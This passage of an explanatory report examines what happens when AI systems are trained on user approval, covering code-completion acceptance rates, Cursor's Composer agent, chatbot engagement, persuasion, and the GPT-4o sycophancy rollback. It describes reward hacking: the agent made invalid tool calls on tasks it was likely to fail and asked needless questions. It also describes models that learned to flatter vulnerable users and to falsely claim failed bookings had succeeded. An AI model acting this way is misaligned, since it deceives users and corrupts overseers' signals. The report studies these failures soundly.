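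Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient method. For any state of the code, the model assigns a probability to each possible output, including showing nothing. It picks one at random according to these probabilities, and the programmer responds. Training then makes that output slightly more likely if the reward was positive and slightly less likely if it was negative. A larger reward causes a larger adjustment, so one acceptance cancels out three rejections. Over many responses, suggestions that people accept more than a quarter of the time become more common.

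The method needs responses to the current version of the model, because responses to an older version don't show how people would react to the new one. Before each training step, Cursor therefore releases the newest version to users and collects their responses, which takes an hour and a half to two hours.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its accept rate was 28% higher, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If people used to accept 30 suggestions out of 100, they would now accept about 30 out of 79. They would read past 49 unwanted suggestions instead of 70, which is a benefit if the accepted ones are as useful as before. Jackson and colleagues don't report whether they are as useful, or whether programmers finish their work sooner.

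### How much time a suggestion saves

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, define the utility of a suggestion as the time it saves. They studied Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, using data from 535 programmers at Microsoft. In slightly simplified notation, their formula is:

δ = *W* − [*V* + *pE* + (1 − *p*)*R*] − *L*

*W* is the time the programmer would need to write the code without a suggestion. *V* is the time spent checking the suggestion, *E* is the time spent editing it after accepting it, and *R* is the time spent writing the code after rejecting it. *L* is the time spent waiting for the suggestion. The tool should show the suggestion only if δ is positive.

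If rejecting a suggestion leaves the programmer with the same writing to do as before (*R* = *W*), the suggestion saves time on average whenever *p* is higher than this threshold:

*P*\* = (*V* + *L*) / (*R* − *E*)

Acceptance provides information only about *p*. It omits the time spent waiting, checking and editing, and the time the programmer would have spent writing the code. The invented examples below assume no waiting time and show how much these omissions can matter. The last column uses Cursor's simplified reward.

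| Suggestion | Writing | Checking | Editing | *P*\* | Chance of acceptance | Average time saved | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of a word | 2 s | 1 s | 0 s | 50% | 40% | −0.2 s | +0.15 |
| Routine ten-line function | 120 s | 15 s | 20 s | 15% | 20% | +5 s | −0.05 |
| Tricky algorithm | 120 s | 60 s | 40 s | 75% | 50% | −20 s | +0.25 |

The reward favors the two suggestions that waste time and discourages the one that saves time. A fixed 25% threshold would be right only for suggestions whose *P*\* is about 25%.

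Acceptance is a better guide when suggestions take similar amounts of time to write, check and edit, because a higher *p* then always means more time saved. Mozannar and colleagues also use acceptance because they could not predict checking time well. Their best model explained only 13% of the variation in how long a programmer spent checking a suggestion.

Acceptance also depends on what the programmer is doing at the time, so some rejections are due more to the programmer's activity than to the suggested code. In a smaller dataset, 21 programmers labeled what they were doing when each suggestion appeared, such as thinking about their code or looking something up. A model predicted acceptance correctly 84% of the time with these labels and 62% without them.

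### Why acceptance favors fragments

Suppose people would accept a seven-line function half the time. If the model shows the whole function, its average reward under Cursor's simplified scheme is 0.25. If it shows one line at a time and people accept 90% of the lines, the average reward is 0.65 per line, or about 4.6 for all seven. The programmer gets much the same code but has to check and accept it in seven steps. The reward Cursor actually uses also depends on the size of the suggestion, which should reduce this problem.

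Mozannar and colleagues tested whether acceptance favors short suggestions. They trained a model on Copilot data to predict whether a programmer would accept a suggestion, then used it to rank candidate answers to 164 Python problems. For each problem, the candidates were beginnings of the same correct solution, ranging from its first token (a word or part of a word) to the complete text. Ideally, the model would have ranked the complete solution first.

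When the model was given only the problem description, the top-ranked candidates ranged almost evenly in length from very short to complete. When it was also given the first one to three lines of the solution, the top candidate ended within the first fifth of the solution for over 60 problems, and for at least 40 it was a single token.

This test shows a bias only in predicted acceptance, because no programmer accepted or rejected anything in it. The bias may come partly from Copilot, because the model learned only from suggestions Copilot had shown, many of which may have been short.

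### Higher rates from fewer suggestions

A filter can raise the acceptance rate without improving any suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues calculated what would have happened if Copilot had used their model to hide 52.9% of its suggestions. Programmers had accepted 22.5% of all the suggestions but only 8.7% of those the filter would have hidden, so hiding them would have raised the acceptance rate.

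The paper gives the new acceptance rate as 45.6%, but the correct figure is about 38%:

(22.5 − 52.9 × 0.087) / 47.1 ≈ 38%

Programmers accepted 225 out of 1,000 suggestions. The filter would have hidden 529, including 46 of the accepted ones, leaving 179 accepted out of 471. The paper's formula overstates the remaining acceptances because it reduces the 225 by 4.6% instead of subtracting 46. With the correction, the filter would still have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 38%, but programmers would have lost a fifth of the suggestions they had accepted. Whether the filter helps them depends on how much time they would save by not seeing the 483 hidden suggestions they had not accepted.

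JetBrains, which makes programming tools, has tested similar filters on its users. In *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) report that the filters raised accept rates by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language. The share of code that came from completions, their main measure of quality, fell by 10% to 14%. The groups were small, and the decreases were not statistically significant.

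They also tested a model that decides whether to generate a suggestion. Among about 3,500 users, the accept rate rose by 2.7% and the share of code from completions fell by 2.4%, and both changes were significant. Users may still prefer the tool that makes fewer suggestions, since they canceled suggestions less often.

A model that saves programmers more time can have a lower acceptance rate. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), programmers spent less time coding with the larger of two CodeLlama models, but they accepted 5% of its suggestions, compared with 9% of the smaller model's. A company choosing by acceptance rate would have picked the smaller model, although the difference in acceptance could be due to chance (p = 0.19).

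### Counting the code that stays

According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company optimized the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor many short, simple suggestions. It began to optimize for accepted-and-retained characters as well, a measure that gives more weight to longer suggestions and excludes code that the programmer accepts and then deletes. A newer model raised the number of accepted-and-retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

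GitHub also ran into the opposite problem. An early version of the model trained with reinforcement learning wrote completions that were too long and full of comments (notes that explain the code to human readers). GitHub responded by penalizing unnecessary comments.

Cursor uses a similar measure, called "Keep Rate," for its coding agent. It tracks how much of the agent's proposed code is still in the user's codebase after fixed periods. Keep Rate is better than a count of accepted suggestions because it reflects what users decide after they have tried the code. But code can stay because nobody has read it, and code with a hidden bug counts as retained until someone finds the bug and removes it.

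### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Cursor's agent, Composer, edits files and runs commands by itself. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and releases a new version of Composer as often as every five hours. In 2026 they reported two ways the agent had learned to avoid negative rewards.

One case involved tool calls, the instructions an agent issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so those examples never produced a negative reward. The agent learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples and treating the invalid calls as failures.

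The agent also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function didn't discourage unnecessary ones, and the agent made far fewer edits. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function, after which the editing rate stabilized.

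Under the rewards in the Tab example, an agent with a 20% chance of success gets an average of −0.05 for attempting a task and 0 for an outcome that doesn't count, so it scores higher by avoiding the task. Cursor intended this for code completion, because a programmer can easily do without a suggestion. But someone who has asked an agent to fix a bug still needs the bug fixed.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving. Each attempted hack works like a bug report that Cursor can use to improve the training.

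This argument is convincing for problems that users notice immediately, such as a pointless question, but less so for code that looks fine and fails six months later, because the agent has already received its reward by then. Jackson and colleagues also say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want, but both hacks happened because the reward didn't capture that.

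Cursor compared versions of the agent on real users and found that the training made edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the codebase and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%.

### Assistants that offer help unasked

A proactive assistant offers help before the user asks. For example, it might see a roommate's text about running out of soap and offer to add soap to the shopping list. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score such assistants on the share of their plans that users accept and the share of users' goals that are achieved in the end. They tested seven AI models on 143 tasks, with another model playing the user. The table shows four of the seven.

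| Assistant | Plans accepted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.1% | 42.1% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 63.7% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.4% | 10.0% |

The simulated users accepted Qwen's plans almost as often as Gemini's, but Qwen succeeded less than half as often. Users accept a plan before the assistant carries it out, so acceptance mostly measures how good the plan sounds. In the bank experiment, customers agreed to a questionnaire they never had to fill in, whereas here the assistant may fail to do what users agreed to.

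Nathani and colleagues suggest training future assistants with rewards for both acceptance and success. This would be safer than rewarding acceptance alone, because an assistant would also have to carry out its plans. But the researchers could check success only because each simulated task came with a known goal and criteria for judging whether the assistant had achieved it. A company would know which plans its real users accepted, but often not what those users were trying to achieve. Nathani and colleagues also told the simulated users to be strict, and they acknowledge that some real people would accept plans without checking them.

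A proactive assistant also has to learn when to say nothing. In Kim, Choi and colleagues' *ProPerSim* (2025), an assistant could make a suggestion every two and a half minutes. At first it did so at every opportunity, about 24 times an hour. After two weeks of training on simulated users' ratings, it made about six suggestions an hour, and its average score had risen from 2.2 to about 3.3 out of 4. The ratings covered only immediate reactions, and Kim and colleagues leave long-term satisfaction to future work.

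### Suggestions that are hard to check

People may also reject a good suggestion because they can't tell whether it is good. A programmer might turn down a rewrite of 40 files that would improve the code, simply because reading it would take all afternoon. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model the chance of acceptance as:

*P*(accept) = σ(κ[Δ*V* − ρ*g*(*d*)])

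Δ*V* is how much better the proposal is for the user than the current version, and *d* is how much the two differ. The function *g* turns *d* into a difficulty, and ρ is how much difficulty puts this user off. A higher κ makes the user respond more decisively to the balance between value and difficulty. σ turns the result into a probability of acceptance, which is 50% when the gain equals the penalty for difficulty.

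Suppose *g*(*d*) is *d*² and ρ is 0.3. The user will probably accept a one-step fix worth 1, which has a penalty of 0.3, and reject a four-step rewrite worth 4, which has a penalty of 4.8. An assistant trained only on immediate acceptance would keep offering small fixes, even if the user never got the more valuable rewrite.

However, small suggestions aren't always a way of gaming the reward. If the assistant can divide the rewrite into four steps, the penalties total only 1.2, and the user can check each step properly. The steps help only if together they produce something the user wants.

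An assistant can also learn from rejections how large a change the user is willing to check. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under their model's assumptions, the assistant learns most about this from a proposal that the user will probably reject. They then simulated users with hidden preferences. When proposals were hard to evaluate, a planner that considered how each response would improve its later proposals reached the user's preferred goal in 51.5% of runs, compared with 21.5% for the best planner that looked only one step ahead. When proposals were easy to evaluate, planning further ahead gave no advantage.

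In the model, people tend to reject what they can't easily check. But some people accept a long change because reading it would be too much work. With these users, rewarding acceptance could favor changes that are too large to check.

### Felt and measured benefit

Programmers may not notice whether accepted suggestions help them. Earlier research cited by de Moor and colleagues found that the acceptance rate correlates strongly with how productive programmers feel, but a trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that programmers can badly misjudge their productivity.

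Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers to complete 246 real tasks. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed the tasks in advance, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

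| | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterward | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The developers believed that AI had saved them a fifth of their time, when it had slowed them down by about as much. They accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time. Acceptance doesn't measure this work, which the formula for utility represents as *V* and *E*.

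A measure of output would not have shown the slowdown either. When developers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code relative to the task's expected length. Cursor publishes a "productivity index" based on the number of AI edits per developer and the typical size of code changes. Both numbers could go up even if the work took longer. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by defining the tasks before deciding which ones could involve AI.

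The slowdown applied to experienced developers working on large, familiar projects with early-2025 tools. Slower work isn't always worse for the developer, and some said that using AI took less effort. METR (2025) considered the slowdown a less robust finding than people's poor estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

METR (2026) began a follow-up with newer tools in August 2025. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the 10 returning developers and 4% less for 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. These figures probably understate the benefit, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. A participant in the first trial reports holding back tasks for this reason too, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*. METR thinks AI was probably speeding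 developers up more by early 2026 than in the first trial, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much.

In another study, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as high, depending on the question. One reason for the gap may be that people use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard that a project doesn't need. They could accept every line of the dashboard's code and still get little value from it.

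Even the estimates of value may be too high. METR looked more closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. It could examine public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

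## What happens when models are trained to win approval, sales or belief change?

Models trained to win approval, sales or belief change usually get better at it, and some also become less honest. The size of this effect varies a lot between experiments, and the most disturbing behavior comes from experiments with simulated users.

A programmer who accepts a bad code suggestion will often run into the bug later, but someone who accepts flattery or a false political claim may never discover the error, so their ratings can't correct it.

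### Rewarding longer conversations

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the chatbot app Chai used its customers' behavior to choose what its chatbots said. The researchers collected 50 million partial conversations between users and characters such as friends, mentors or fictional heroes, and labeled each reply by what happened next. In the simplest version, they labeled the last reply before the user stopped writing as bad and all earlier ones as good. They then trained a reward model to predict these labels. The chatbot wrote four possible replies to each message, and the app showed the user only the one with the highest predicted score.

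These labels count against any reply that ends a conversation, whatever the reason. If a character told a tired user to go to bed and the user went, the reward model would learn to give that reply a low score.

According to the paper's abstract, conversations became up to 70% longer, although the largest gain in its tables is 51%. A separate 30-day test compared three versions of the chatbot, each with a different reward model, against the same chatbot without one.

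| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Irvine and colleagues give only relative changes, so the 30% increase could mean that 13 out of 100 new users came back instead of 10, or 2.6 instead of 2.

Rewarding continued conversation produced the longest conversations but brought back the fewest additional users. Conversation length was therefore a weak proxy even for Chai's own goal of retaining users. The researchers assumed that people who talk longer are enjoying themselves, and didn't measure whether anyone was better off, for example less lonely.

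### Learning which users to flatter

Chai used its reward model only to choose among replies that the chatbot would have written anyway. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the model itself is trained on ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used other language models to play all the users.

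The simulated users rated replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model to produce more replies like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second, then repeated the process with new conversations.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
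| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | No mention that the booking had failed | Claim success, or discourage the booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | Leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. In one conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medication from the pharmacy to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and gave advice on not getting caught.

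In the first version of the therapy setting, every user rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits. Because this is unrealistic, Williams and colleagues then made most users reward good advice and only a small minority reward encouragement. Each user came with a short profile, and the minority's profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

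A little arithmetic shows why a small minority is enough. Let *q* be the probability that a particular user rewards encouragement. Encouragement raises such a user's rating by *G* and lowers anyone else's by *L*. It increases the average reward if:

*qG* > (1 − *q*)*L*

If *G* and *L* are equal, encouragement increases the expected reward only when *q* is above 50%. A model that has no information about its users would have to use a *q* of 2% for everyone, so it would give good advice. But if profiles reveal who belongs to the minority, *q* is close to 100% for those users and close to 0% for the rest. The model can then collect the extra reward from the minority without losing any from the majority.

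In a follow-up, the researchers gave vulnerable users and other users identical starting profiles and messages, so the model could tell them apart only from how the conversation went. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users.

The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward harmful replies, but it can't show how many real people would reward them. The researchers wrote the instructions for the ratings, and in the booking setting the tool failed every time. They reply that the result matters as long as a few real users give such ratings. It seems plausible that someone who wants permission to keep drinking would.

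Standard tests would have missed the problem. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Those tests use general questions, and the harmful behavior appeared only with vulnerable users.

### Choosing the reply most likely to change someone's mind

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied 76,977 adults in the UK. Most of them discussed a political issue with an AI model that argued for an assigned position, and they rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement between these people and a control group.

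The researchers used 56,283 conversations from their first experiment to train a reward model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's opinion. In the second experiment, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model picked one. They also tried a simpler method, training the persuading model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. The table shows the effects on two Llama models.

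| Method | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks replies | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |

The reward model raised the smaller Llama model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly equal to that of a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Accuracy fell slightly, by about one more inaccurate claim in every 45. An AI model with web search checked the claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

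More persuasive models also made more factual claims. The reward model added about one claim per conversation. Telling models to use facts and evidence raised persuasion from 8.3 to 10.6 points, but it sharply lowered the accuracy of some models. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78% with others.

Making false claims doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up information, its claims became less accurate, but it did not become more persuasive. More likely, a model gets more of its claims wrong when it produces many of them quickly.

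The reward model had much less effect on commercial models, adding an average of 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models may write replies so similar that selecting among them makes little difference.

They also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would produce an effect of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 in their experiments. The AI would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of about six claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

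None of these figures measures whether people benefited. The researchers assigned the position to argue for, and a person who moved 10 points toward it may have learned something or been misled.

### Competing for sales, votes and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. They gave the models real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles to work from, and instructed them to stay faithful to these sources.

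For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose which product they would buy, which candidate they would vote for or which post they would like. The simulations were based on short biographies, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The researchers then trained the model on the version that most of the simulated people preferred. A second method also trained the model to predict their comments on both versions.

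The paper's abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 6.3% means that a trained model's pitch beat the untrained model's pitch 56.3% of the time, when an even contest would give 50%, and no one actually bought anything. The abstract's election figures are even less comparable, because the gain in votes comes from Llama and the rises in disinformation and populism come from Qwen.

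The absolute levels are easier to interpret, so the table shows the share of messages that an AI checker flagged before and after training with the second method.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitch | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Invented numbers in a speech | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist language in a speech | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
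| Encouragement of unsafe acts in a post | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Invented numbers in a post | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's change from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more pitches out of 1,024. El and Zou ran the checker three times, and in two runs it flagged the same number of pitches before and after training. The rise is very weak evidence that training made the pitches more deceptive.

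The evidence is much better for Qwen's social media posts. The abstract reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation, meaning about 49 of 1,024 posts contained invented numbers, up from 17. The increase was similar in all three runs. But Llama's posts became more popular with the simulated audience while the share with invented numbers fell by more than a quarter, so winning likes didn't require making things up.

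The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misleading pitches and populist language increased again, but on average, invented numbers in speeches did not increase and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

In the only experiment with real people, participants compared pitches from Llama before and after training. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost the same as in the simulation. The statistical test treats the choices as independent, but they came from only 38 people, so the result is less certain than its tiny p-value suggests. The experiment also supports only half of the paper's argument, because it measured whether people preferred the trained model's pitches but not whether those pitches misled them.

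### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI used people's approval as a training reward on a far larger scale. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, but began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as single-mindedly pursuing human approval, especially through excessive flattery or agreement. When a user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe," ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

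In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the GPT‑4o update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

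Stored memories of a user also made the flattery worse in some cases. This fits the experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which information about users helped the model identify which users to flatter. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report a test of the same update without the ratings, so it is uncertain how much of the problem the ratings caused.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Several versions of a ChatGPT update had done well on tests of intelligence and safety, so OpenAI tried them on some of its users. Users preferred the answers from one version, called HH, and were more likely to come back every day. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had said that it felt off and was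 too eager to validate people.

OpenAI confirms that expert testers had doubts and that the favorable user tests outweighed them. The company had no test for sycophancy that could have stopped the release. Both measures of success, whether users preferred the model and whether they returned daily, favored the version that OpenAI had to withdraw, while a few employees noticed the problem by talking to it.

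Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the late-March version that OpenAI restored was one of them. Hackenburg and colleagues had tested a version of GPT-4o dated March 27, which may have been the same one. It changed people's opinions by 3.5 points more than a version from the previous August, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The researchers couldn't see how OpenAI had trained either version, so they can't tell whether user ratings contributed to these differences.

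Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died. Case reports can't show how often such crises happen or how many would have happened anyway, but they show how much can be at stake when a chatbot agrees with everything.

### What flattery does to people's judgment

Controlled experiments give better evidence of cause and effect, though for milder outcomes. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first compared 11 AI models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

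The researchers then ran two experiments in which a total of 1,604 people considered conflicts with others. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model. People who got sycophantic responses became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these responses as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

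The last finding matters most for training, because a company that compared the two kinds of response by rating or by willingness to return would have chosen the one that made people less willing to make up. The study recorded what people said they would do, not whether they later apologized. Some of them may have been right, but the model had only their account of the conflict, so its agreement gave them little reason to be more certain.

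### What OpenAI says it optimizes for

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for. It added that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. But OpenAI also said it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful.

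A user's return is better evidence of usefulness than a long conversation, but people also return to things that are bad for them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 ChatGPT users, by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since lonely people may simply use ChatGPT more. But it was still poor evidence that someone was doing well.

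OpenAI made its product less validating with GPT-5, which it released the same month. Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists tested it and found it better than GPT-4o at recognizing mental health problems, but some users complained that it was colder. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

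In December, Altman asked employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals," according to a *Wall Street Journal* report on Magzter. The report says he believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on such signals and could now benefit from them, since they had greatly increased ChatGPT use.

By July 2026, OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) advised finance chiefs to judge AI by the work it completes rather than by its number of active users. That is a better measure, but the advice is for businesses choosing what to buy and doesn't describe how OpenAI trains ChatGPT. None of these statements gives the weight of user ratings in training, so people outside the company can't tell from them whether that weight has risen or fallen since the GPT-4o update.

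### How much approval reveals about quality

Companies should not ignore ratings, because most people dislike wrong or confusing answers and know better than any outside judge what they were trying to ask. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful and says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Low ratings may be more informative than high ones. Chai's users gave the maximum of four stars to 84% of the replies they rated. When Irvine and colleagues trained reward models to avoid one-star replies, or replies with one or two stars, conversations became about 9% to 10% longer. A reward model trained to favor four-star replies had no clear effect. This is only evidence about engagement, but it makes sense that people agree more about what is bad than about what is excellent.

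However, a low rating can penalize the right answer. In the booking experiment, the simulated users gave low ratings when the assistant admitted that the booking had failed. A real traveler might do the same out of annoyance, but would be much angrier to arrive at the hotel and find no reservation.

The *Wall Street Journal* report also describes how OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. According to the report, as quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, early versions with a lot of this training were not much better on OpenAI's tests of science and reasoning. People may have preferred them for good reasons that such tests don't measure, such as clearer explanations, or for the flattery, and we can't tell which from their choices alone.

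Ratings are most trustworthy when users can check the answer before they rate it. Someone who asks how to rotate a photo can immediately see whether the instructions work, but someone who asks whether to quit their job may not know for years whether the advice was good.

### Filters, mixed rewards and penalties

Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to filter out harmful conversations before training, even if users had liked them. They tried several versions, including one that used the flagged conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. That question is harder for a filter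 to flag than a false claim because it looks like ordinary helpfulness.

Companies can also mix approval with other rewards, as OpenAI does. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 for quality and 6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If quality has a weight of 60% and approval 40%, the honest reply scores higher overall, 7.2 to 6.6. If a new approval signal shifts the weights to 45% and 55%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.9. Training favors whichever reply scores higher, so a modest change in the weights can cause a large change in behavior. This may be roughly what happened with GPT-4o.

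Williams and colleagues added safety examples to the training data, but the model still learned to encourage harmful habits in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. It also scored better on the publicly available safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the fix had worked.

Penalizing inaccurate claims looks more promising, at least for political persuasion. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, making up information didn't help the model persuade people, so a penalty for false claims might not make it much less persuasive. Adding the two effects in their table suggests that a Llama model with both kinds of training would be about 2.6 points more persuasive than one with neither, with a share of accurate claims about 2.7 points higher. They did not train a model with an accuracy penalty, so this is untested.

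Such a penalty wouldn't do much about flattery or omissions. A chatbot that tells someone their business idea is brilliant hasn't made a claim that a fact-checker could look up, and one that leaves out the dangers of gambling may say nothing false. OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to block a release over problems with a model's behavior even if users liked the model in tests, which means sometimes releasing the version that users rate lower.

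## Can researchers measure how an agent influences people, and not only whether it succeeds?

Researchers can partly measure how an agent influences people. They can count its manipulative tactics, compare an agent told to manipulate with one that wasn't, and test whether people still change their minds once they know the agent's goal. The weakness is that experts define "manipulative" differently and often disagree about whether a particular message is manipulative.

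### One payment, two meanings

Persuading people to give to charity usually counts as a success. In *Persuasion for Good* (2019), Wang and colleagues studied which strategies get people to donate, as groundwork for a persuasive dialogue system. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, one AI model tries to get money out of another by any means and for no particular cause. This test also counts payments, but treats them as a warning sign rather than a success.

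Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested both kinds of request on people. Some of their 274 participants talked to an agent raising money for Save the Children, and others to an agent modeled on MakeMePay. A third group used a hotel-booking assistant that promoted "featured" hotels. In the two money scenarios, participants decided whether to pay and chose an amount up to $100, knowing that the money wasn't real.

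About half the participants had first taken a short lesson on how AI models learn. Among the rest, 41 of 54 paid the charity agent and 11 of 34 paid the MakeMePay agent, which had no cause. Those who paid gave almost the same amount on average, $62.54 to the charity agent and $60.82 to MakeMePay, so someone who saw only a $60 payment couldn't tell which agent had received it.

Classifying the agents' techniques isn't enough to show how they influence people either. An AI model sorted their sentences by strategy and labeled only 40 of the MakeMePay agent's 3,610 sentences as deception or sabotage. It labeled 6.4% of that agent's sentences as appeals to scarcity, such as a claim that an offer is about to end. The figure for the hotel assistant was 15%, although Fan and colleagues had designed it as an example of ethical persuasion.

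They also note that OpenAI reported success rates of up to 57% when the target was an AI model, compared with 32% for human targets in this study. AI models may be easier to persuade to give up money than people are, but the comparison is loose because the setups differed and the human targets had only imaginary money to lose.

### Google DeepMind's two measures

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, set out Google DeepMind's method for studying how an agent influences people as well as how much. They distinguish two harms:

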